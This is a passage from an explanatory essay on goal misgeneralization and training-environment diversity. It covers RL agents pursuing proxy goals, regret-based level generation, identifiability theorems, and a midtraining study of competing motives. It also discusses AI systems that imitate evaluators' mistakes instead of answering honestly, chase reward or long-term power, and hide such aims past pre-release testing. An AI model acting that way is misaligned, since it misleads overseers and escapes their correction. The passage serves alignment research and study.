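With smaller shares, agents still did well in ordinary levels. In distinguishing levels they skilfully reached the corner or the dish, so the problem was their goal, not their skill. In the third game, the researchers counted the keys the mouse was carrying, because a mouse has no use for more keys than there are chests.

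In the key game, agents trained only on distinguishing levels, with 10 keys and 3 chests, did worse on the ordinary levels, with 3 keys and 10 chests. The ordinary levels were now the unfamiliar ones, so training has to include both kinds.

The 2% that worked in CoinRun lies between these thresholds, but it was the smallest nonzero share Langosco and colleagues tried, so even less might have been enough. There is no reason to expect the same threshold in every game, and further experiments with the cheese and the dish show how easily it changes.

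One of these experiments changed only what the agent sees. The agent receives the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of thing. In the main experiments, one grid marked the cheese and six identical grids marked the dish, which made the dish more prominent and gave the agent a slight bias toward it. With a single grid for the dish, domain randomization worked fairly well even with very few distinguishing levels. Adding more dish grids made the wrong goal much more likely, although the mazes and rewards were the same.

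Longer training lowered the threshold a little. When distinguishing levels made up 0.1% of training levels, agents in the dish game gradually stopped pursuing the dish as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, since more training should bring the policy closer to the best one and so reduce ε. Extra training helped less as the share of distinguishing levels shrank further, even when training ran to 1.5 billion steps.

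Wrong goals also differ in how much reward the agent loses by pursuing them. A mouse that reaches the dish first ends the run without getting the cheese. In the key game, a 20-step detour for useless keys reduces the value of the next chest by only about 2% at the study's discount factor of 0.999, unless the run reaches its limit of 128 steps. By the formula above, the smaller the loss per level, the larger the share of levels needed to rule out the wrong goal.

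An agent's earlier training may also matter. The maze agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* kept preferences from an earlier stage, and agents trained to seek objects with more distinct features later pursued more kinds of object. Two agents could therefore need different amounts of correction in the same game.

### An adversary that looks for regret

A designer who knew that the mouse was heading for the corner could add levels with the cheese elsewhere, but designers often do not know what the wrong goal is. For such cases, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose finding the corrective levels with a rule called minimax expected regret. The statistician Leonard Savage studied this rule in 1951, and Michael Dennis and colleagues used it in 2020 to choose training levels for reinforcement learning agents.

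The regret of a policy in a level is the gap between the best return possible there and the return that the policy gets:

regret(π, θ) = best return in θ − return of π in θ.

The table shows this calculation for a mouse that always goes to the corner and stays there. The levels are made up, the discount factor is 0.9, and the cheese is worth 1.

| Level | Best return | Mouse's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
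| Cheese in the corner, 5 steps away | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0 |
| Cheese in the corner, 20 steps away | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0 |
| Cheese in a dead end, 5 steps away | 0.656 | 0 | 0.656 |
| Cheese walled off completely | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training becomes a contest between the agent and an adversary, a program that chooses the levels. The adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret is highest, here the one with the cheese in the dead end. The agent trains on such levels until its regret there falls. The adversary then looks for whatever levels now have the highest regret, and the process repeats. The agent's aim is to make its highest regret as low as possible:

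minimise over π the maximum over θ of regret(π, θ).

The adversary needs only the intended reward, not a description of the wrong goal. If the mouse is ignoring the cheese, the levels that expose this have high regret.

An adversary that looked only for low returns would work much worse. In the table, the mouse gets 0 in both the level with the dead end and the impossible one, so this adversary would not favor the level the mouse could learn from. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this approach in the corner game. For most mixes of training levels, about 80% of the levels the adversary stored were impossible, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels it started from. The agents did badly even in ordinary mazes, probably because they so rarely received a reward to learn from.

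### What minimax regret guarantees

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in their second theorem that if a policy's maximum regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average return in deployment is within ε of the best, whatever mix of levels it meets there. This bound does not depend on α, the share of distinguishing levels in training.

The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level. A single policy could then act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore at most ε on average over any mix of levels. In the earlier example, with a tolerance of 2%, such a policy would lose at most 0.02 in deployment, whereas the policy pursuing the proxy could lose more than 0.45.

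Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best return for every possible mix of levels must have a maximum regret within ε of the lowest achievable, even if another training method produced it.

If an imperfect adversary finds levels whose regret is within η of the highest, the guarantee weakens only from ε to ε + η. But the levels that matter must be among those the adversary can choose, and the reward must remain reliable in them.

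The guarantee can weaken considerably when the agent sees only part of the level. If the cheese lies behind one of two identical doors, a mouse that cannot see through them must sometimes choose wrongly, so no policy can avoid some regret. If that unavoidable regret is 0.3, the agent has no incentive to bring its regret below 0.3 in easier levels, because the adversary will keep choosing the levels with doors. A tolerance of 0.02 then guarantees only that the policy will be within 0.32 of the best return, even in a deployment where every level allows zero regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a 2024 refinement by Beukman and colleagues that could address this.

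### Replaying and editing levels

Real adversaries cannot examine every level, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing methods that approximate the search. They used a version of prioritized level replay (PLR), which stores a set of levels (4,096 in this study). In some rounds, it draws new levels from the ordinary training distribution, estimates the agent's regret in each and keeps those with the highest estimates. In others, it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their regret estimates.

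If 1% of levels are distinguishing, a batch of 256 new levels contains two or three of them on average. A mouse that heads for the corner will have high regret on them, so they tend to stay in the store while ordinary levels drop out. The mouse then trains on distinguishing levels much more than 1% of the time.

The other method, ACCEL, does the same but also edits the levels it has just used for training. In the main experiments, it made 12 small random changes to each level, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. These changes never moved the cheese or the dish, or altered the number of keys and chests, so a distinguishing level usually stayed distinguishing. ACCEL could therefore turn one rare distinguishing level into many similar ones.

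Both methods require the best possible return in a level, which is usually unknown. The researchers tried two ways of supplying it. The practical one uses the highest return any run has achieved in that level during training. The other, called the oracle, calculates the true value, for example by finding the shortest path to the cheese. For each level of the key game, it checks 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests. The oracle is feasible only for small games like these, but it shows what a better estimate could achieve.

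In the corner game, every combination of regret-based method and estimate taught agents the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, a tenth of the share domain randomization needed. Some combinations worked with even fewer. ACCEL with the oracle did very well in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. PLR with the practical estimate was generally the least robust of the regret-based methods.

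The gains required a moderate increase in training time. In the two cheese games, training took about 80 minutes with the regret-based methods and 40 minutes with domain randomization, because estimating regret requires extra runs. Domain randomization would not have performed as well even with twice the time. In the dish game, domain randomization with small shares of distinguishing levels did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did within 200 million.

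An agent with a good average score can still fail in a few places. One test used 122 versions of a maze with a fixed starting point, each with the cheese on a different square. Agents trained with better methods, or with more distinguishing levels, found the cheese on more of the squares, but some still failed on squares where other agents succeeded. The results shown are for only one seed per training method, so the location of a particular failure may be due to chance.

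### When the search fails

PLR can only replay levels it has drawn, so it will never find a distinguishing level if the training distribution contains none. ACCEL has the same problem when its edits cannot turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. In both cases the adversary chooses the worst of the available levels, but none of those levels penalises the proxy.

Bad estimates of regret can also mislead the search. In the key game, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomization. Suppose a level has a best possible return of 3, but the agent has never scored more than 1 there because it spends its time collecting keys. If it scores 1 again, its true regret is 2, but the practical estimate is 0, so the adversary discards a level that the agent needs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain that distinguishing levels of this game have so few chests that an agent is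 unlikely to get a high return in them by luck. ACCEL did even worse than PLR because it multiplied the wrong levels.

The estimate worked better in the cheese games, where the mouse can reach the cheese by accident. One such run is enough to show that the agent could earn more reward in that level than it usually does.

More recent work has improved the estimates. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) argues that two widely used estimates miss the hardest levels. One, like the practical estimate above, depends on the agent having had at least one good run. The other favours levels where the agent does better than it expected, but on hard levels the agent tends to do worse than it expected.

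Their alternative estimates regret using the agent's own predictions. During training, the agent learns to predict how much reward it will get from each position. If it passes through a position with a predicted return of 0.8 but ends up with 0.2, the new estimate counts the difference as a sign that a better policy was possible. This can reveal high regret even in a level where the agent has rarely done well.

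Mead and colleagues tested the idea in mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent can ignore both, but in a few the door blocks the only way to the exit. On test mazes that required the key, agents trained by PLR with either of the older estimates did extremely poorly. PLR with the new estimate beat all the existing methods they compared it with.

Larger mazes made the rare levels harder to find by random sampling. When the training mazes grew from 13 by 13 to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21, methods that replay or edit random levels, such as PLR and ACCEL, performed much worse than a new method in which a second network learns to design levels. This network builds each part of the maze only when the agent is about to see it, which makes it easier to identify the design choices that caused problems. Training with the new method took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL.

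These experiments tested whether agents could learn a rare skill, not whether they pursued the wrong goal, and the two problems may need different methods. To avoid wasting time on impossible mazes, Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level that the agent has never solved. A mouse has also never solved a level if it always walks past the cheese there, so this rule could remove the level that would correct the mouse's goal.

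### Which kind of variety?

In CoinRun, 100,000 varied levels all had the coin at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues conclude from this that "diversity of a different sort is needed" to prevent a wrong goal. Similarly, thousands of new starting positions would have made little difference to the monster-fighting agent if every run had still ended while the monsters were alive.

Training may include the right kind of variation too rarely to rule out a wrong goal. In a further test of the corner game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues mixed ordinary levels with some in which the cheese lay within a square region around the corner, and varied the region from a single square to the whole maze. Domain randomization produced low returns at every size, while the regret-based methods sometimes succeeded because they gave the agent more practice on levels where the cheese had moved.

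Changing the edits that ACCEL makes gives the clearest comparison. The researchers started with training distributions that contained no distinguishing levels. With edits that changed only the walls and the starting point, ACCEL could produce an endless variety of mazes, all with the cheese in the corner. When the researchers replaced the last of the 12 edits with one that moved the cheese to a random place, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels and agents learned to seek the cheese. The same approach worked for the dish and for the keys and chests, even with the practical estimate of regret. The researchers did not have to tell the adversary which wrong goal the agent was pursuing, but they did have to give it an edit that could separate that goal from the intended one.

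## Can any set of training environments settle the goal completely?

Training environments can settle an agent's goal only if they include every kind of situation in which the remaining candidate goals would lead to different behaviour, and the reward is right in each one. Researchers have proved that a few environments are enough in some special cases, where they know the form of the rule or reward in advance. Outside those cases, more environments rule out some wrong goals and leave others. When training is imperfect, more environments can even make a wrong goal acceptable again.

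### What a new environment rules out

Suppose that training always finds a policy that is exactly optimal in every training environment. A goal G then fits a set of environments S if an agent that pursues G perfectly also does as well as possible on the intended goal throughout S:

fit(S) = { G : best(G, σ) ⊆ best(intended, σ) for every σ in S }.

If the designer adds a second set, T, a goal has to fit both, so

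fit(S and T together) = fit(S) ∩ fit(T),

where ∩ picks out the goals that the two sets have in common. The result can be smaller than fit(S) but never larger. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same reasoning for an observer who tries to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour in several environments.

The table gives a made-up example, with four possible goals for a mouse that trains only in small mazes.

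| Goal | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | Cheese elsewhere, with a yellow ball nearer the mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Go to the corner | Fits | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Go to the nearest yellow thing | Fits | Fits | Ruled out |
| Reach the cheese in small mazes and the corner in large ones | Fits | Fits | Fits |

Moving the cheese rules out the corner goal for good. It creates no new ambiguity, because the mouse could already have learned to seek yellow things. But a mouse with any of the remaining goals does perfectly in every training level, so it can fail only in kinds of levels that training left out. As the designer adds levels, the remaining failures occur in less and less familiar situations, which can make it look as though the ambiguity has moved.

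The last goal in the table is as contrived as Goodman's "grue", and a learner may be very unlikely to adopt it. Seeking yellow things is a much simpler goal, and Langosco and colleagues' agents did learn to prefer a yellow gem to a red line.

### How a wider set can let a wrong goal back in

Real training finds near-optimal policies, and developers usually measure how close a policy is to optimal by averaging over all levels. By this standard, adding levels can enlarge the set of acceptable goals.

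The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Returns run from 0 to 1, and training may produce any policy whose average return is within 0.02 of the best. An agent that pursues the proxy goal gets no return in distinguishing levels and matches the best policy in all others. The designer then quadruples the size of the training set by adding only non-distinguishing levels.

| | Original set | Wider set |
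|---|---|---|
| Levels | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Distinguishing levels | 40 | 40 |
| Share of distinguishing levels | 4% | 1% |
| Average loss from pursuing the proxy | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Within the tolerance of 0.02? | No | Yes |

The original set excludes the proxy, but the wider set doesn't, even though it contains every level of the original. In general, if the agent loses an amount c on each of k distinguishing levels, the proxy becomes acceptable once the total number of levels reaches k·c/ε. Here that is 40 × 1/0.02, or 2,000, so doubling the original set would have been enough to make the proxy acceptable.

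The proxy goal becomes possible again because the developer averages return over levels. If the agent had to come within 0.02 of the best return in every level, the 40 distinguishing levels would rule out the proxy no matter how many other levels there were. Minimax regret avoids this dilution because it depends only on the level where the agent's regret is highest.

The example also assumes that the tolerance stays at 0.02. A developer who trains longer on the wider set may get closer to the best policy, and a tolerance below 0.01 would exclude the proxy again. The calculation, like Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem about rare corrective levels, shows only which policies could pass training.

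### When the evaluator can be wrong

Friedl and colleagues study the ambiguity in systems that have information their developers lack, such as a code checker that detects bugs its trainers would miss. They want such a system to be honest, which they define as giving the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. They call an agent robustly capable on a set of distributions if it acts optimally in each one.

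Their general lemma concerns two goals that have the same optimal policies throughout training but differ in at least one new situation, where every policy that is optimal for the second goal does very badly on the first, the goal the developers train for. By the lemma, if the training method may produce any agent that is robustly capable in training, it may produce one that pursues the second goal in the new situation.

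The proof uses an agent that pursues the second goal perfectly everywhere. Its policies in training are optimal for that goal, and therefore also for the first, so the agent is robustly capable in training. The method may produce this agent, which does very badly on the training goal in the new situation.

Friedl and colleagues then apply the lemma to training in which an evaluator, such as a human engineer, judges the system's answers. The system earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. They call an agent an evaluation simulator if it predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of answering honestly.

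Under one of their two theorems, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator if the evaluators make learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can see, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Suppose that 70% of programs with a certain unusual structure contain a bug, but the engineer approves 90% of all programs with that structure. The answer "correct" then gets an average reward of 0.9, and "faulty" gets 0.1. An agent that knows these figures believes that such a program is probably faulty, but its best policy is to call the program correct.

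Random mistakes do much less harm. If the engineer could recognise every bug but entered the wrong label 10% of the time, "faulty" would earn 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 and "correct" would earn 0.34, so the honest answer would still earn more.

The other theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Honesty and simulation then earn the same reward on every training example, so by the lemma, a method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce either an honest agent or a simulating one.

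According to the two theorems, the code checker may fail by learning to imitate the engineer if its training data leave out programs with subtle bugs. If the developer adds those programs and the engineer labels them wrongly in a predictable way, a fully capable system will certainly imitate the engineer. More diverse training therefore helps only if someone can label the difficult programs correctly.

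### What "may" leaves open

The impossibility result depends on the training method being indifferent between capable agents. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. As an example of a method that is not indifferent, they give one that keeps training until the agent reaches a certain level of capability. This method distinguishes a skilled agent from an unskilled one, but it does not help choose between two agents that are equally skilled in training.

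Real training methods favour some solutions over others. The CoinRun agents, for example, consistently learned to run right. If an inductive bias favoured honesty just as consistently, training would produce honest agents despite the ambiguity. Developers could rely on this only if they knew about the bias and had reason to expect it in the system they were building.

Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training strategy based only on behaviour "with certainty produces an honest agent". A method that produced honest agents 999 times in 1,000 would be consistent with that conclusion. The theorem gives no probability of failure, so it leaves open whether imitation of the evaluator is a remote risk or the usual outcome.

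Other demanding premises are that the agents are exactly optimal and that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. The theorem on learnable mistakes also assumes that the agent makes a single decision and that its answer does not change the facts in question. Relaxing optimality could help or hurt. An imperfect agent may fail to learn the evaluator's mistakes, but imperfect training can also leave in place a wrong goal that loses a little reward.

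### The reward must be right in the new environments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the designer's reward is reliable on distinguishing levels. They acknowledge that this may not hold in practice, because designers are more likely to get the reward wrong in unusual cases.

There is reason to expect mistakes in exactly the levels that distinguish two goals, because they force the designer to decide which goal the reward should favour. Where both goals lead to the same behaviour, the designer can safely leave that open. For example, "be helpful" and "be helpful unless it would cause harm" lead to the same answers to most questions, but not to the request for advice on stealing that InstructGPT answered. Since OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, training on more questions of this kind might have reinforced such answers.

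A reward with some errors can still favour the intended goal. Suppose the proxy goal is mistakenly rewarded in a share w of the distinguishing levels and the intended goal is rewarded in the rest. Across these levels, an agent that always pursues the intended goal earns an average of 1 − w, and one that always pursues the proxy earns w. If w is 0.3, the intended goal earns more, 0.7 against 0.3. But an agent that can recognise the levels with the faulty reward can earn 1 by pursuing the proxy there and the intended goal elsewhere. As with the engineer's labels, errors that follow a pattern do more damage than random ones.

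Searching for high-regret levels could make this worse, because the adversary calculates regret from the reward the designer wrote. In a level where that reward is wrong, an agent that does what the designer wanted has high regret, so the adversary will select the level for further training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare distinguishing levels and look for behaviour that is safe despite the uncertainty.

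Better evidence can improve the reward. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Similarly, a new tool might let an evaluator directly check something they previously had to guess. But Friedl and colleagues doubt that developers will ever be able to observe every fact they want to ask about.

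### How many environments identify a rule?

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method of the same name for training predictors on data from several environments. The developer records which environment, such as a photo collection, each training example came from. The method looks for features that a single classifier can use optimally in every environment. If green backgrounds go with birds more strongly in one collection than in another, the best weight for green backgrounds differs between the collections, and the method should discard that feature.

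Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments this takes. They assume unlimited data from each one. Every example combines invariant features, whose relationship to the label never changes, with dₑ environmental features, whose relationship to the label varies. If the features combine linearly and there are E environments, the method's best solution uses only the invariant features if and only if

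E > dₑ.

A made-up example with two environmental features shows why. The table gives the average greenery and brightness of bird photographs. Car photographs have the same averages with the opposite sign, and the random variation is the same everywhere.

| Photo collection | Greenery | Brightness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 2 |
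| Deployment | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Greenery and brightness each vary between the first two collections, but their sum does not. A classifier trained on only these two can give the sum the same weight in both, which improves its accuracy, so the method selects a solution that uses it. In deployment, the sum indicates the wrong label. The sum is different in the third collection, and no other weighted combination of greenery and brightness has the same average in all three. Three environments are therefore enough to discard two misleading features.

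Photographs have far more environmental features than this, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect developers to have fewer environments than such features in most real problems. The original theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues also required the number of environments to grow with the number of parameters. Arjovsky and colleagues called this pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

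When the features combine in a non-linear way, the number of training environments no longer determines whether the goal is settled. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on examples close to those in the training environments, and all the features on other examples. With 100 environmental features, one version differs from the ideal predictor on at most about four in a million training examples. In a new environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinary predictor on almost every example. If the misleading correlations are strong and reverse there, it is wrong on about 97% of examples.

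This predictor nearly satisfies the practical version of the method's objective, and Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that it will often score better on that objective than the ideal predictor. They do not show that training would find it. Training environments that covered nearly the full range of possible ones would prevent the failure, but then ordinary training should work about as well.

Even the right environments may not be enough if the training method uses them badly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a small problem in which any features that are strictly invariant across the training environments are also invariant across the whole family of environments. The practical version of invariant risk minimization still fails on this problem because it allows predictors that do not meet the strict definition of invariance.

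### How many environments identify a reward?

Results in inverse reinforcement learning are more encouraging. Amin and Singh first remove the harmless ambiguity, which comes from multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding the same amount to each. They rescale the rewards to run from 0 to 1, so 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. New environments can then reduce the ambiguity that remains.

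In one of their examples, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y on the way. A maze with different walls can show that y is rewarding, and another can show how much the agent values y compared with x. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, the observer learns something about how much more it values x.

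An observer who can design any environment needs very few to estimate an agent's reward for each state. Amin and Singh's method first has the agent choose between pairs of states. Each environment can test many pairs at once, so each one halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar series of environments finds the worst. The method then has the agent choose between staying in a state and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds shows where the state's reward lies between those two extremes, and each environment can test all the remaining states together. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, the procedure takes about 21 environments, seven for each of the three stages.

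An observer can usually use only certain environments, and can learn at most what the agent does in all of them. Amin and Singh simulated an observer who could change a 10-by-10 maze only by building walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. After 25 mazes, the largest error averaged 0.97 when the observer chose mazes at random and 0.27 when it chose each new maze to rule out as many rewards as possible.

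An error of 0.97 is almost as large as the smaller rewards. Random mazes seemed to stop helping after a while, and Amin and Singh suggest that by then the observer may have learned everything it could from typical mazes in that distribution.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that two environments can be enough for a different kind of agent. This agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied, so it takes every action with some probability and takes better actions more often. The probabilities carry more information than a single best action would. Even so, an observer who knows the policy π in one environment can explain it with the reward

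f(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·Σ T(s′|s, a)·v(s′)

for any choice of the numbers v(s). Here s is a state, a is an action, λ is the size of the bonus for variety, γ is the discount factor, and T gives the probability that the action leads to each next state s′, over which the sum runs. The number v(s) stands for the value of being in state s, including future rewards. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, which leaves 100 free.

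The ambiguity arises because an agent may choose an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads. The observer can usually tell these two explanations apart by watching an agent with the same reward in a second environment, where actions lead elsewhere or the discount factor is different. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to an added constant. If the environments are too similar, small errors in estimating the policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

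A developer could in principle use such methods to find out what goal a trained agent has learned. But the proofs assume that the agent acts optimally on one fixed reward in every environment. A mouse that seeks cheese in small mazes and the corner in large ones violates that assumption, and language models can learn such conditional behaviour. The proofs also assume a fixed list of states. Cao and colleagues point out that an observer can learn nothing about the reward in a state the agent never reaches, so a developer who observes the agent only in mazes without a yellow ball cannot learn how much it would value one.

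### What a robust agent must know

Diverse environments may not settle an agent's goal, but they can force it to learn how the world works. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that does well under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model describes which things affect which others, so it can be used to predict the effects of interventions.

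The proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose, as an illustration, that an agent can take a sure payment of 0.5 or a bet that pays 1 if it rains. Someone now makes it rain with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If p is the natural chance of rain, the bet becomes the better choice when

q + (1 − q)·p > 0.5.

If an optimal agent switches to the bet at q = 0.2, then p must be 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. The same test can reveal causes. If the switching point moves when someone lowers the air pressure but not when someone turns a barometer's needle by hand, the agent's decisions reflect the fact that pressure affects rain and the needle does not.

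Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent is optimal under every shift of this kind and every random mixture of them, its policies are enough to recover the causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. If the agent is slightly short of optimal, the recovered model may miss weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall.

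The theorem covers single decisions, such as predictions and classifications, that do not change the parts of the world on which the outcome depends. It also requires that the best decision depend on how the environment behaves, because otherwise the agent would have nothing to adapt to. It has rare exceptions, such as when a variable affects only how much an outcome varies, not its average. Friedl and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan that extends part of the result to decisions that do affect the world.

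Later work covers agents that act over many steps. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) recovers an environment's true dynamics from the policy of an agent that can pursue many different goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends this result to agents that act partly at random and do well only on average over a set of tests.

In Nayebi's tests, the agent must bet on whether an action will succeed more than k times before trying it n times. If the action works 30% of the time and n is 100, the best bet is "more than k" for the 30 values of k from 0 to 29 and "at most k" after that. Subtracting 0.5 from 30 and dividing by 100 puts the estimated chance of success at 0.295. Longer tests allow better estimates, while a test with a single attempt requires hardly any knowledge of the environment.

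Nayebi also proves that an agent that sees only part of its environment must remember whatever it needs to predict the results of such tests. But no theorem of this type can show that an agent must keep track of differences that the tests do not measure. Even perfect results leave some questions open. For example, if each of two treatments cures half of all patients, these success rates do not show whether a patient cured by one would also have been cured by the other.

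The causal model does not determine the agent's goal, because Richens and Everitt's proof takes the utility function as given. They also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for any utility that depends on the model's variables. An agent whose goal is to get the coin and one whose goal is to run right can therefore use the same knowledge of enemies and obstacles. Friedl and colleagues note that in 2025 Bellot and colleagues relaxed the assumption of a known utility, but only for proxy goals that stay statistically correlated with the intended goal after a shift. Going to the corner stops being such a proxy once the cheese is equally likely to be anywhere in the maze.

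## Does the ambiguity persist in large language models?

Training data can leave a language model's motives as undetermined as the goals of the game-playing agents. Documents that describe the intended motive can push a model towards it, but in one experiment a few contrary examples undid most of the effect. Questioning the model did not reveal the change. More varied training has reduced some failures in commercial models, but training on close copies of a test has sometimes lowered a model's failure rate on that test without improving its behavior elsewhere.

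### Several motives, one reward

The behavioral selection model, a December 2025 framework for predicting AI motives, extends the idea of a near-optimal set to what a system is trying to do. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) call it the clearest discussion they know of about how AI systems' behaviour generalises.

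The framework treats a trained system as a collection of internal computations that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the computations behind rewarded actions. A motive is a computation that favours whatever actions it predicts will bring about some outcome. To judge how strongly training favours a motive, one draws a diagram of causes and effects and asks whether pursuing that outcome also helps the motive keep its influence. For a system that writes code, a simple diagram is

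actions → tests passed and grader pleased → reward → influence after training → long-term effects.

A motive can aim at any point in this chain.

| Aim | Example | Likely behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Something that leads to reward | Pass the tests and please the grader | Depends on the mixture of aims; may resemble training |
| The reward itself | Get the highest score | Keeps chasing scores, or whatever stands in for them |
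| Something that influence makes possible | Gain power in the long run | Seeks power when it has the chance |

If the system understands how its training works, all three motives lead to the same high-scoring actions. The third does so because a low-scoring system would lose its influence before it could use that influence.

A model with the motive the developer wants may score lower than a model with one of these. If the grader sometimes rewards cheating, a model that tries to please the grader scores higher than one that works honestly. Similarly, the code checker scored higher by imitating an engineer's predictable mistakes than by being honest.

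Under the framework, real systems are unlikely to earn the highest possible reward. Many models finish training without trying cheats that would have earned more reward, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned from text. Inductive bias therefore still matters. Developers also test models before release and retrain the ones that fail, which should remove open reward-seekers but could spare a system that hides a long-term aim. A 2026 clarification adds that the framework leaves out reflection. A system that thinks about its own aims might change them, and that change could matter more than anything training selected.

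One commenter asked what happens when a system keeps learning after release, since training then has no clear end. The reply was to pick a moment and ask which motives will have influence then. Another commenter argued that the first dangerous systems will be far from optimal, so researchers would learn more by studying a model's tendencies before selection begins. The same commenter noted that companies already shape motives by training on written descriptions of good character, which doesn't fit easily into a framework about reward.

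### The charter and the coin

Baines, Bostock and colleagues tested whether written descriptions can determine which of two motives a model learns (*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, 2026). Their models act as dispatchers in an invented world, assigning trading voyages to crews that bid for the work. A dispatcher can follow a charter, whose rules divide work among qualified crews and never mention price, or it can maximise profit by hiring the cheapest crew.

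In one training example, a voyage of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. The table shows three of the five crews, with prices worked out from their bids.

| Crew | Skill | Total price |
|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 510 |
| Jorra | 2 | 815 |

The charter requires a crew's skill to match the difficulty of the voyage. Kest is the only qualified crew and also the cheapest, so following the charter and saving money both lead to choosing Kest. If Uvara cut its price by 200 coins, it would be the cheapest crew but still unqualified, and the two motives would lead to different choices.

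The researchers took models that had learned only to predict text and applied midtraining, which is further training on ordinary documents before fine-tuning. Some models trained on memos, blog posts and audit reports from a world where AI dispatchers follow the charter. Others trained on similar documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and a control group trained on unrelated text. All the models then learned to follow instructions, and after that they learned the task from 8,192 examples. Finally, the researchers tested them on voyages where the motives conflict.

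The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, chose the charter's crew. In the last two columns, 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, favoured one motive over the other.

| Midtraining documents | All examples ambiguous | 164 favour profit | 164 favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| About profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

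When all 8,192 examples were ambiguous, they produced a model that followed the charter either 90% or 5% of the time, depending on the midtraining documents. But 164 examples that favoured profit cut the 90% figure to 13%, only 8 points above the control model trained on the same examples.

The profit documents had a more durable effect. After 164 examples that favoured the charter, the model trained on those documents chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%. Baines and colleagues describe this as a reversal, but the model still chose profit more often than the charter, which it followed 38% of the time. The control model followed the charter 77% of the time after the same examples, so the profit documents still had a considerable effect.

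The 164 examples can have a large effect because the other 8,028 fit both motives and give no reason to prefer either. Suppose an ideal reasoner starts with odds of nine to one in favour of the charter, and each of the 164 examples is 10% more probable if the dispatcher is maximising profit. If the examples are independent, they multiply the odds in favour of profit by 1.1¹⁶⁴, or about six million. Neural networks do not reason this way, but the calculation shows how easily consistent evidence can outweigh a starting preference.

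A small number of examples can also help the developer. In CoinRun, for instance, moving the coin in 2% of levels corrected most of the failure. The 164 charter examples raised the control model's score from 37% to 77%. In Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, they raised the control's score from 43% to 85%, while the version trained on charter documents and only ambiguous examples reached 75%. Midtraining would be most useful when the developer does not know which wrong motive the examples should rule out, or when the fine-tuning data contain unnoticed mistakes.

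About five times as much midtraining on the charter raised the figure only from 13% to 17%. When trained on ambiguous examples alone, the model kept choosing the charter's crew as that crew became more expensive. Adding the 164 examples that favoured profit made it more sensitive to price, and it abandoned the charter more often as the price difference grew.

### What the models said about themselves

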